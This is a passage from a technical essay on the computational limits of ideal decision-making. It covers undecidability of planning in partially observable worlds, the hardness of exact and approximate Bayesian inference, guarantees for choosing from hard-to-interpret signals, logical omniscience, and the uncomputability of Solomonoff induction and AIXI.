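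Random transitions, acting as coin flips, make up for the missing memory. Suppose the record contains the value i followed by the value j, which should be equal. The check flips a red coin twice for each unit of i and an orange coin twice for each unit of j. It also flips a blue coin and a green coin once each for every unit of either value. A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. The check returns "different" if red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is, and "same" if blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is. Usually no coin is lucky, and the check returns no verdict.

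If i and j are equal, all four coins get the same number of flips, so the two verdicts are equally likely. If the agent copies a 10 as a 22, the red coin gets 20 flips while the blue and green coins get 32 each, which makes "different" at least 2,048 times as likely as "same". Smaller errors would change the odds less, so the world also tracks the difference between i and j modulo 12, which takes only 12 states. If the difference is not a multiple of 12, the verdict is always "different".

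A whole record passes if every check in it returns "same" and fails if every check returns "different". Otherwise it does neither. For a correct record, passing and failing are equally likely, but a single wrong value makes failing at least 2,048 times as likely as passing. The agent submits record after record, and reaches the goal if one passes before ten have failed. The outcome depends on whether the machine halts:

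- If it halts, the agent can submit the correct record over and over. The chance that ten copies fail before one passes is 1/1,024, so with enough copies the agent succeeds with probability above 0.99.
- If it never halts, every record contains an error. Whatever the agent does, it succeeds with probability of at most 0.01.

An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem. The gap between them is so large that an estimate of the best chance of success that was always within 0.49 of the truth would tell them apart, so no algorithm can produce such an estimate. Rote shows that one can widen the gap until the two probabilities are as close to 1 and 0 as desired. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a maximum error below one-half, and a program that always answers "one-half" is never off by more than that.

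The general problem is at least as hard with observations as without them, because an agent with a useless sensor is a special case of an agent with a sensor. Removing observations made planning easier with a short fixed deadline, but not here, because the list of actions can be arbitrarily long.

The plans in this proof are far longer than any an office robot would face. By Rote's estimate, a run of m steps requires about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the record, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies for a ten-step run. But a planning problem with few states and actions can also be undecidable. In another proof, Rote constructs a single automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols for which string existence is undecidable even though only the starting probabilities vary. In planning terms, the world, the actions and the goal are all fixed, yet no algorithm can determine, for every initial belief, whether some plan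 succeeds with probability above 1/4.

### Choosing an action without judging its value

The theorem is about determining how good the best policy is, while an agent only has to choose an action. A small extension of the proof shows that an agent cannot always choose well either.

This construction uses a machine that can halt with output 0 or output 1. The agent's first action sends it to one of two worlds like the one above. In world A, only records of runs that end in output 0 can pass, and in world B, only records of runs that end in output 1. If the machine outputs 0, the agent can succeed with probability above 0.99 in A but at most 0.01 in B. If the machine outputs 1, the reverse is true.

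Suppose an algorithm always returns a first action, and picks the better one whenever the two differ in value. One could write a program that applies this algorithm to the planning problem built from the program's own code, then outputs 1 if the algorithm chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. Whichever action the algorithm chooses, the program's output makes the other one better, so no such algorithm can exist. Every algorithm that always returns an action will, on some problem, choose a first action that loses at least 0.98 of the achievable probability of success.

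### Total, average and discounted reward

So far, utility has been the probability of reaching a goal. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, explain how to carry the results over to rewards. If the agent receives a reward of 1 once, on reaching the goal, its expected total reward equals its probability of success. If it instead stays at the goal and receives 1 at every step there, its expected long-run average reward equals that probability. The result about the gap between 0.99 and 0.01 therefore applies to both criteria. It doesn't carry over in this way to discounted reward, because discounted reward also depends on when the agent reaches the goal.

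| Criterion | Is the best expected value above k? | Can an algorithm get within any chosen margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward up to a fixed deadline | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Discounted total reward | Undecidable | Yes |
| Undiscounted total reward | Undecidable | No |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | No |

If the agent sees the state, polynomial-time algorithms can answer the exact question for all four criteria.

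Discounting makes approximation possible because it limits how much the distant future can be worth. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Numbering the steps from 0, everything from step n on is worth at most

$$\sum_{t=n}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^n}{1-0.99} = 100 \times 0.99^n$$

For n = 917, this is about 0.0099. An agent can therefore find the best policy for steps 0 to 916, act arbitrarily afterwards, and lose at most 0.01 out of a possible total of 100. This gives the task a deadline, so an algorithm can solve it in principle. But with two observations and two actions, working backwards through all the histories would take roughly 4⁹¹⁷, or about 10⁵⁵², computational steps.

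The exact comparison stays undecidable. Suppose an agent without observations earns 1/2 at every step while it feeds symbols to an automaton. Once, whenever it likes, it can cash in. That step pays 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 if it isn't, and every later step pays 1/2 again. An agent that never cashes in receives a discounted total of 50. If it cashes in after a string of n symbols that the automaton accepts with probability p, it expects

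$$50 + 0.99^n\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The best total is thus above 50 exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a string exists. But if the shortest one has 10,000 symbols, finding it adds at most about 10⁻⁴⁴ to the total, so a planner that aims to be within 0.01 of the best total can ignore it.

An algorithm can plan over longer and longer horizons to calculate increasingly close upper and lower limits on the best total. If the best total differs from 50, both limits will eventually be above 50 or both below it. If it is exactly 50, then 50 will always stay within the limits, and the algorithm can never distinguish a tie from a difference too small to detect yet. The two-world argument still applies, so no algorithm can always choose an exactly optimal first action. But here the designer can keep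 the loss from its mistakes within any chosen margin.

With discounting, undecidability is a weak objection to a standard that judges whether an agent is trying, because falling 10⁻⁴⁴ of a point short of the maximum doesn't show that it isn't. The objection is much stronger without discounting, because an agent may be unable to tell near-certain success from near-certain failure.

A designer can't just add a discount to avoid the problem, because that may change the agent's goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, success at step 917 counts for about a ten-thousandth as much as immediate success. This discount is accurate if the robot has a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step. But if the principal wants the parcel found, however long it takes, an agent that discounts is maximizing a different utility.

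Planning for total or average reward remains undecidable when the agent takes account of risk. Latha and colleagues prove this for three common measures that could replace expected value: expected value minus a penalty for variance, the average of the worst outcomes, and entropic risk. In their constructions, each policy yields a fixed reward with some probability p and nothing otherwise, so any measure that rises with p ranks the policies as expected value does.

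### When costs are always positive

Another way to keep the distant future from mattering too much, besides discounting, is to give the agent a target to reach. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that must reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. Approximating that lowest cost is undecidable if costs can be any integers, including negative ones, but decidable if they must be positive integers.

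A betting game shows why negative costs make the lowest expected cost difficult to approximate. The agent feeds a string to an automaton, gains 1 if the automaton accepts it and loses 1 if not, and then either plays again or leaves for the target. If the automaton accepts some string with probability above 1/2, each round with that string is profitable on average, and the agent can push its expected cost below any number by playing enough rounds before leaving. If there is no such string, the expected cost is never below zero. An approximation algorithm would therefore have to distinguish a lowest expected cost of zero from one of minus infinity.

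With positive integer costs, every step costs at least 1, so if a policy's expected cost is B, the chance that it takes more than 100B steps is at most 1 percent. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the lowest expected cost, which lets a planner set a deadline that good policies will very probably meet. The bound is doubly exponential: it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. They also prove that some problems have optimal costs of this order, so a better analysis can't lower the bound much. They report that their algorithm still performs well on many standard examples, where it can often stop early.

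Some questions about certainty are also decidable. An algorithm can determine whether any policy reaches a target with probability exactly 1, because the answer depends only on which states are possible at each point, not on how probable they are. With 20 states, there are only about a million sets of possible states. Whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1, as in the mailbox example, is undecidable because the answer also depends on the probabilities.

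### Restrictions that restore decidability

The threshold question for reaching a goal becomes decidable if the designer limits the agent's memory in advance. Asadi and colleagues note that the question is then equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which algorithms can always determine. An agent can do well with little memory. For example, a mailbox robot that remembers nothing and sets out with probability 0.001 at every step succeeds about 99.5 percent of the time. But Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, point out that the question remains undecidable if the agent can use any finite amount of memory, with no limit set beforehand.

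Asadi and colleagues restrict the world instead. In a revealing POMDP, each time the world enters a state, there is a positive chance that the agent receives a signal that identifies the state with certainty, though it may wait a long time for one. They show that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target. Because each such signal removes the agent's uncertainty about the state, they can prove that planning up to a calculable horizon captures nearly all of the value. The same holds for goals that never end, such as returning to the mailroom again and again.

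Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, require only that the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. An agent that knows the state will then never lose track of it, though it may never learn the state for certain. Even so, an algorithm can approximate the agent's best chance of reaching a target to within any margin of error. If the agent stays long enough in one part of the world, it either learns to distinguish the remaining possibilities with as much confidence as it likes or has only finitely many beliefs to consider.

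The broken mailbox sensor violates this condition, because mail can arrive without the robot noticing. An agent that sees everything except its principal's taste satisfies it, as long as that taste never changes. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) shows that if the agent can tell from its observations whether it has met its goal, any POMDP in which knowledge of the state is never lost can be translated into one like this, where the only hidden fact is which of several fixed environments the agent is in. So even without a deadline or a discount, an algorithm can approximate the agent's best chance of eventually bringing the right fruit. If the principal's taste can change without any sign, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

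## Updating beliefs exactly on evidence

Even an agent that makes a single choice between two options, with no long plans to search through, may be unable to find the better option, because it first has to work out what its evidence implies. For the robot's mail sensor, that took one line of arithmetic, since only one hidden fact mattered and the robot knew the sensor's error rates. But evidence usually bears on a question through many other uncertain facts, and then the calculation can be intractable.

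### A formula as a belief network

A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a compact way to write down probabilities for many variables at once. It has a node for each variable and arrows between some of them, which never form a loop. The variables with arrows pointing to X are X's parents, and a table gives the probability of each value of X for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of a complete set of values:

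$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The mailbox and its sensor make a network with one arrow, from "mail is waiting" to "the sensor reports mail". The probability that both are true is 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184. A network saves space when there are many variables. A full list of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240 numbers.

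Inference means calculating the probability that some variables have certain values, usually given the observed values of others. It is intractable in general, and Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sorts out which restrictions make it feasible. To show where the difficulty comes from, Kwisthout turns the formula ¬(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₃ into a network:

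1. Each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ becomes a variable that is true with probability 1/2.
2. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose parents are the parts it applies to. Its table is the ordinary truth table, so every entry is 0 or 1.
3. The last of these variables, V, is then true exactly when the whole formula is true.

Of the eight assignments, only the one that sets all three variables to false makes this formula true, so V is true with probability 1/8. For a formula with n variables, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. It is above zero exactly when the formula can be made true. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that Gregory Cooper used an encoding of this kind in 1990 to prove that exact inference is NP-hard.

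How hard inference is depends on what one asks about V:

| Question about the network | Same question about the formula | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of V above 0? | Does any assignment make it true? | NP-complete |
| Is it above 1/2? | Do more than half of the assignments make it true? | PP-complete |
| What is it exactly? | How many assignments make it true? | #P-hard |

The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many certificates there are instead of whether there is one. An exact count also shows whether there is one, so a problem that is hard for #P is also hard for NP. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes inference as hard for #P and therefore for NP.

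Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula can be hard even when the NP question, whether any exist, is easy. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996), Roth reduced inference in belief networks to counting satisfying assignments and proved that counting is intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no "not". Setting every variable to true satisfies any such formula. An agent can therefore easily tell that an event is possible and still be unable to compute its probability efficiently.

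### Settling for an approximate probability

An agent rarely needs a probability to the last digit. Whether it can efficiently come close depends on how one measures the error and on whether there is evidence to take into account. An estimate q of a probability p has an absolute error of at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε. It has a relative error of at most ε if

$$\frac{p}{1+\varepsilon}\ \le\ q\ \le\ p\,(1+\varepsilon)$$

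When p is 0.001 and ε is 0.05, any estimate from 0 to 0.051 meets the absolute standard, but only estimates between about 0.00095 and 0.00105 meet the relative standard.

Without evidence, a small absolute error is easy to achieve. A program can run the network forward many times, drawing each variable's value after its parents' values, and count how often the event occurs. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, 50,000 runs give an error of at most 0.01 with at least 95 percent confidence, however many variables the network has. Guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard even without evidence. The only estimate within a fixed factor of zero is zero itself, so a program that met the relative standard would distinguish zero probabilities from positive ones, and could therefore determine whether a formula encoded in the network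 can be made true.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities within an absolute error is also hard: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed absolute error below 1/2. Kwisthout notes that their proof uses only one observed variable and gives each variable at most three parents.

The following construction shows how a single observation can do so much damage. Take a formula's network and add a fair coin A and ten more fair coins. Let the observed variable E be true in two cases: A is heads and the formula is true, or A is tails and every other coin is heads, including those that set the formula's variables. If k assignments satisfy the formula, then

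$$\Pr(A \text{ is heads}\mid E)=\frac{k}{k+2^{-10}}$$

This probability is 0 if the formula can't be made true and more than 0.999 if it can, so an estimate within 0.49 of the true value would distinguish the two cases. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always answering "one-half" does. The same was true of every algorithm, however slow, for planning without a deadline.

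| | Fixed absolute error | Fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | Tractable by sampling | NP-hard |
| With evidence | NP-hard for any error below 1/2 | NP-hard |

Sampling fails here because the evidence is improbable. The simplest way to estimate a conditional probability is to run the network forward many times and discard every run that doesn't match the agent's observations. If exactly one assignment of 50 variables satisfies the formula, about one run in 2 × 10¹⁵ matches. Ordinary evidence can be just as improbable. If a robot records 100 independent readings, each with two equally likely values, the probability of that exact record is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Better methods exist, but the theorem shows that none works efficiently on every network.

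Huggins reports that Dagum and Luby's hardness result also applies to randomized algorithms in general, unless NP is contained in RP. RP is the class of problems for which some fast randomized algorithm never answers yes wrongly and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it at least half the time. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* finds that several other relaxations used in practice don't make inference efficient in the complexity-theoretic sense either. So calling a mind "approximately Bayesian" doesn't yet explain how it could be fast.

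The hard networks contain logic gates, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, tie the hardness of approximation to such extreme probabilities. The relevant quantity is the largest factor by which a variable's parents can change the probability of one of its values. This factor is 0.92 / 0.05, or 18.4, for the mail sensor and has no finite bound for a logic gate. If the factor stays moderate and the agent has observed only a few variables, a sampling algorithm gives a small relative error in polynomial time.

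Kwisthout reports that without the limit on observations, the problem is NP-hard again for any factor above 1. One report from the mail sensor can change the odds by a factor of at most 18.4, but ten independent reports can change them by a factor of more than four trillion, so a long run of noisy readings can act much like a logic gate.

### Networks that are nearly trees

Exact inference becomes tractable when the network resembles a tree closely enough. The standard measure of this resemblance is treewidth, as given in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015). Two variables count as linked if an arrow joins them or they share a child. The variables are put into overlapping groups, and the groups are arranged in a tree, so that every linked pair is together in some group and the groups containing any one variable are connected.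 The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves.

An algorithm can then work through the tree one group at a time, passing on only what the next group needs. If each variable has d possible values and the treewidth is w, the largest table it handles has d^(w+1) entries. The robot's mailbox is an easy case because every group is a pair. Whether mail is waiting depends only on the step before, and each reading depends only on whether there is mail at that step. For 1,000 steps, the robot needs about 2,000 tables of four entries each, although the mail could have come and gone in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Updating the belief state one step at a time is an example of this method.

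Suppose instead that 900 yes-or-no variables form a 30 × 30 grid, and each depends on its neighbors above and to the left. The treewidth is at least 30, so the largest table has at least two billion entries. Formulas lead to high treewidth when the same variables appear in many clauses, which connects distant parts of the network.

Exact inference is tractable when the network has low treewidth and each variable has few possible values. Low treewidth is also necessary for any algorithm that must handle arbitrary probability tables, but the proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as do the lower bounds for observable POMDPs. Kwisthout observed in 2015 that approximate methods often seem to do reasonably well on networks of high treewidth, and that nobody knew whether this had a firm theoretical basis.

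### Choosing without calculating the probability

An agent can often tell which option is better with only a rough idea of the probability. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a working paper from August, Liu (2026) studies how hard the choice itself is when everything else about the decision is as simple as possible.

The possible states, their prior probabilities, the actions and the utilities are all fixed, and there may be as few as two states and two actions. Only the evidence varies. The agent receives a signal, which is a string produced by a circuit from the true state and some random bits, and it knows exactly what the circuit is. Liu gives the example of an investor who understands how a firm's condition, records, reporting choices and audit together produce a public disclosure, but has no table of how likely each disclosure is in each condition. The circuit is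 easy to run, but calculating the probability that it would produce the signal received may require counting the random strings that lead to that signal, and there are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 random bits. The size of an instance is the length of the circuit's description plus the length of the signal.

Liu proves that if P ≠ PP, a tractable rule that chooses an optimal action for every circuit exists only when one action is best in every state. In that case the agent can ignore the signal. The assumption that P ≠ PP is mild, since P ≠ NP would imply it.

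The apples and oranges show how the proof works. Suppose the principal prefers each with probability 1/2, and that the agent gets a payoff of 1 for buying the right fruit and 1/4 for the wrong one. Take any formula, and let the circuit set its variables at random. If the formula comes out true, the circuit reports the principal's taste correctly, and if it comes out false, the circuit reports the opposite. The agent reads "apples". If a share z of all assignments makes the formula true, then by Bayes' rule

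$$\Pr(\text{apples}\mid\text{report of apples})=\frac{\tfrac12 z}{\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12(1-z)}=z$$

The agent should therefore buy apples if more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula and oranges if fewer than half do, so choosing the right fruit means answering the PP-complete majority question. Liu's own construction uses less extreme reports so that it works for any number of states and actions.

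When z is exactly 1/2, either fruit is optimal, so the choice provides no information. Liu prevents such ties for every formula by adding two random bits that select one of four equally likely branches. Two branches test the formula on a random assignment, the third succeeds for every assignment but one, and the fourth always fails. With three variables, a formula that is true for exactly four of the eight assignments has an overall success rate of 15/32, and one that is true for five has a rate of 17/32.

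As with discounted rewards, the wrong choices in this proof can lose too little utility to matter. With 100 variables, the probability of apples can differ from 1/2 by as little as 2 × 10⁻³¹. Liu's other theorems concern choices that lose much more utility.

### A guarantee after every signal

Suppose the agent only has to earn a fraction c of the best possible expected payoff, but has to do so after every signal that can occur. For an action d, let u(d, θ) be its payoff in state θ, and let M(θ) be the highest payoff available in that state. The largest fraction that a fixed action can guarantee is

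$$\gamma_{\text{sig}}=\max_{d}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{u(d,\theta)}{M(\theta)}$$

Always buying apples earns the full payoff when the principal wants apples and a quarter of it when the principal wants oranges. The reverse holds for always buying oranges, so the threshold is 0.25. An agent can guarantee this fraction without reading the signal, but Liu proves that if P differs from NP, no deterministic tractable rule can guarantee a larger one.

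For two states, the proof uses the agent's purchases to find an assignment that makes a formula true, if one exists. Suppose the formula has 100 variables. Setting the first variable to true gives one shorter formula, and setting it to false gives another. We build a circuit that picks a random assignment of the remaining variables and sends a ping if the assignment makes the first shorter formula true and the principal wants apples, or if it makes the second true and the principal wants oranges. We then tell the agent that it has heard a ping. If only the second formula can be made true, the ping proves that the principal wants oranges, and an agent that guarantees more than 0.25 has to buy oranges. Likewise, it has to buy apples if only the first can be made true. If both can be made true, either purchase works. We keep the shorter formula that matches the purchase and repeat with the next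 variable. After 100 purchases, every variable has a value, and checking that one assignment shows whether the original formula can be made true.

Here the agent may have conclusive evidence for oranges and still buy apples, losing 0.75. But the conclusive ping may have a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. A rule that fails only on signals like that would look perfect in ordinary testing.

The exact figure of 0.25 shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to 1.25 / 2, or 0.625. Wherever the zero is, no tractable rule can guarantee to lose less than the full 0.75 after every signal.

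Choosing at random helps a little, since an agent that buys each fruit with probability 1/2 has an expected payoff of 0.625 whatever the principal wants. On the original scale, this guarantees at least 0.625 of the best possible expected payoff after every signal. Liu shows that random rules can't efficiently improve on the best such lottery if RP differs from NP. They don't help at all with choosing exactly optimally, because a random rule matches the optimum only if every action it might pick is optimal.

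### A guarantee on average

It seems fairer to judge the agent by its average payoff over all signals, which forgives failures on very rare ones. The corresponding threshold compares the best average payoff without any signal to the average payoff of an agent that knows the state:

$$\gamma_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\max_d \sum_\theta \Pr(\theta)\,u(d,\theta)}{\sum_\theta \Pr(\theta)\,M(\theta)}$$

For the fruit, this is (½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) / 1 = 0.625. Liu proves that if BPP differs from SZK, no tractable rule can guarantee a larger fraction of the best average for every circuit. BPP contains the problems that a fast randomized algorithm answers correctly at least two-thirds of the time on every instance. SZK, or statistical zero knowledge, contains the problems for which a powerful prover can convince a skeptic that the answer is yes while revealing essentially nothing else. The assumption that the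 two classes differ is stronger than P ≠ NP, but Liu points out that the security of several cryptosystems depends on it.

One of the hardest problems in SZK is to tell whether two circuits produce very different or very similar random outputs. Suppose an agent could guarantee 0.7 of the best average score. Let the signal come from the first circuit if the principal wants apples and from the second if the principal wants oranges. A standard technique first amplifies the contrast, so that the two output distributions are either at least 99 percent different or at most 1 percent different. If they are very different, the signal almost always reveals which fruit the principal wants, so the best average is at least 0.99 and the agent averages at least 0.693. If they are nearly the same, no rule can average more than 0.635. The agent's average score on a moderate number of simulated signals therefore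 shows which case holds, so such an agent would put all of SZK in BPP.

Unlike the near-ties in the first theorem, these losses are large and frequent. Suppose the principal's message is encrypted with a public key, and the agent knows how the encryption works but doesn't have the private key. Only one message could have produced the ciphertext, so an exact Bayesian would know what the principal wants, in effect breaking the cipher. A real agent that can't read the message and buys apples on a guess is trying just as hard to serve its principal, but by the expected-utility formula it fails to maximize half the time.

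Allowing a rule to use randomness and to miss its target with some fixed probability leaves the threshold at 0.625. What does help is a limit on the number of signals. Liu's sampling method simulates N signals for each state, records how often each signal appears, and then chooses as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. It earns at least a fraction c of the best average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

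$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2U^2 C}{(1-c)^2V^2}\left(K\ln|A|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

where K is the number of possible signals, |A| the number of actions, U the largest payoff, V the best average payoff without a signal, and C the sum of the squared prior probabilities. For the fruit, with c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, ten possible signals require 2,719 simulations per state and 1,000 signals require about 178,000. A signal made of 100 unrestricted bits would require more than 10³². Liu also proves that no method that relies only on a fixed set of simulated signals can do much better in the worst case.

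| What the rule must guarantee, for the fruit | Tractable for any circuit | If there are only a few possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | Never | Still intractable with two |
| A fraction c of the best after every signal, without randomness | Up to 0.25 | Still intractable with two |
| A fraction c of the best average, with high probability | Up to 0.625 | Any c below 1, by sampling |
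| A fraction c of the best average, without randomness | Up to 0.625 | Unknown |

Sampling can't give a guarantee after every signal, because one of two signals may be so rare that it never appears in the simulations. This hardly matters on average. Liu conjectures that the unknown case is tractable.

These are again worst-case results, and Liu stresses that particular sources of evidence may be easy to interpret, for instance because their signals' probabilities are easy to calculate. The mail sensor is one such source. But an agent's designers often can't choose what evidence it will encounter, and Liu suggests that a sender might deliberately make information hard to extract.

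### Certainty about logic

In all of these examples, the agent knows the formula or the circuit completely but does not know what follows from it. Probability theory does not allow this kind of ignorance. A coherent agent, one whose degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability, must give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

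Coherence by itself can be cheap. An agent that is certain every variable is false can find its probability for any formula by checking that one assignment, and its beliefs will be perfectly coherent. It will also be unable to learn anything. The demand becomes expensive for an agent with an open mind. If an agent gives every assignment some chance, its probability for a formula is 1 only if the formula is true under all of them. Recognizing when this happens is as hard as deciding whether a formula can be made true, since a formula is a logical truth exactly when its negation can't be. In first-order logic, which adds statements about "all" and "some" objects, no algorithm can always tell whether a sentence is a logical truth. (Solomonoff's prior, which covers everything a computer can output, is uncomputable as well.)

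Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement in 1967. In ordinary probability theory, a possibility is anything that logic permits. Hacking counted as possible whatever the agent has not yet worked out to be impossible, so an agent must respect a logical fact only once it knows that fact. The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. That argument is much weaker if neither the agent nor the bookmaker has discovered that the loss is certain.

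Daniel Garber later showed how to relax logical omniscience without giving up coherence. He wanted, in part, to explain how a long-known fact can support a new theory. A Bayesian who is already certain of the fact can't become more confident in the theory by learning the fact again, but may become more confident after discovering that the theory implies it.

On this approach, the agent that reads "apples" can be uncertain about the principal's taste and about whether most assignments satisfy the formula. It might give each answer a probability of one-half and rationally buy either fruit. But Hacking's requirement doesn't specify how much the agent should work out. An agent that never examines its instructions would have very few logical facts to respect, so it could meet the requirement while serving its principal badly. Other philosophers keep logical omniscience as an ideal of perfect rationality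 and judge ordinary thinkers by a lower standard.

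## Learning an unknown world: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The agents in the planning and inference problems start with a correct description of their situation. The robot knows how often mail arrives and how often its sensor is wrong, and the agent that receives a signal knows the circuit that produced it. A designer who can't supply such a description needs an agent that learns one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer can generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with reward maximization to define AIXI, an agent that maximizes expected reward exactly even though it starts knowing almost nothing about its world. No computer can run AIXI, and even the prior is uncomputable.

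### A prior over everything a computer can print

Take a universal computer U, which can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin for each one. It prints symbols as it goes and can't take them back. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here p ranges over programs, each cut off at the bit that completes x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose the robot has recorded 0101010101, a 20-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 35-bit program prints "01" five times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the longer one. If no other program fitted the record, the robot would assign probability 0.99997 to the next bit being 0.

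The probability that y comes after x is M(xy)/M(x), by ordinary Bayesian updating on the evidence x. Researchers call this method Solomonoff induction.

Solomonoff induction is appealing as an ideal because it assumes so little. Its predictions converge on the correct ones if the data come from any computable probability distribution. Leike and Hutter (2015) recount in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this convergence is fast. If a predictor that knows the true distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff induction is expected to make only about E plus a multiple of √E. Choosing a different universal computer changes the number of errors on a deterministic sequence by at most a constant.

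M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print 0101 and then run forever without printing anything else, so M(0101) is larger than M(01010) and M(01011) together. Theorists call a function with such gaps a semimeasure. The missing probability matters a great deal once an agent has to act.

### Why the prior is uncomputable

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever some program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases, and its limit is M(x). Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called lower semicomputable. At any moment, though, the total may be far too low, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x.

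Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program can calculate M. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that prints a sequence one symbol at a time: 0 if M gives 1 a probability above one-half of coming next, and 1 otherwise. Each symbol has a probability of at most one-half given the earlier ones, so M gives the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^(−t). But if the second program has 1,000 bits, it alone contributes 2^(−1000) to the probability of every initial stretch. M would then have to give the first 1,001 symbols a probability of at most 2^(−1001) and at least 2^(−1000), which is impossible.

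Prediction requires the conditional probability M(xy)/M(x), which is a step harder to compute than M. A program can approach the numerator and the denominator from below, but their ratio may rise or fall along the way. If the totals so far are 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.5. If the program then finds another way to print x that doesn't continue with y, the denominator may rise to 0.4, and the estimate falls to 0.25. The estimates converge, so the conditional is limit computable, but they don't provide a reliable lower or upper bound.

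### Levels of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts uncomputable questions by how many times they switch between "there is" and "for every" before reaching something a program can check. The class Σ₂ᵖ, from the discussion of planning in advance, has the same form but allows only short strings and a fast check. The arithmetical hierarchy allows numbers of any size and a check that takes any finite time.

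| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a k such that … | Does this program ever stop? |
| Π₁ | For every k … | Does it run forever? |
| Σ₂ | There is a j such that, for every k … | Does it print only finitely many symbols? |
| Π₂ | For every j, there is a k such that … | Does it print infinitely many symbols? |

Δₙ contains the questions that belong to both Σₙ and Πₙ. Δ₁ is therefore the class of decidable questions, and Δ₂ is the class of limit-computable questions. The level of a number such as M(x) is the level of the question "is it greater than q?", so lower semicomputable functions are Σ₁.

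The halting problem lies in Δ₂, since a program can guess "runs forever" and switch to "halts" if the other program stops. The guess changes at most once, and the final guess is correct. The question about infinitely many symbols is outside Δ₂. Each new symbol counts in favor of "infinitely many", each long wait without one counts against it, and no method of guessing settles on the correct answer for every program. To answer such questions, a computer would need an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem on request.

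### From prediction to action

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment ν gives a probability for every sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture, ξ, of all lower semicomputable environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

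K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that specifies it, so simple environments again get the most weight. AIXI then follows a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{h_{1:t}}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\xi^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

where ξ^π(h) is the probability of the history h under ξ if the agent follows π, and the discounts γ_t have a finite sum. This is the formula for exact maximization again, with rewards in place of the principal's utility and ξ in place of whatever beliefs the agent happens to have.

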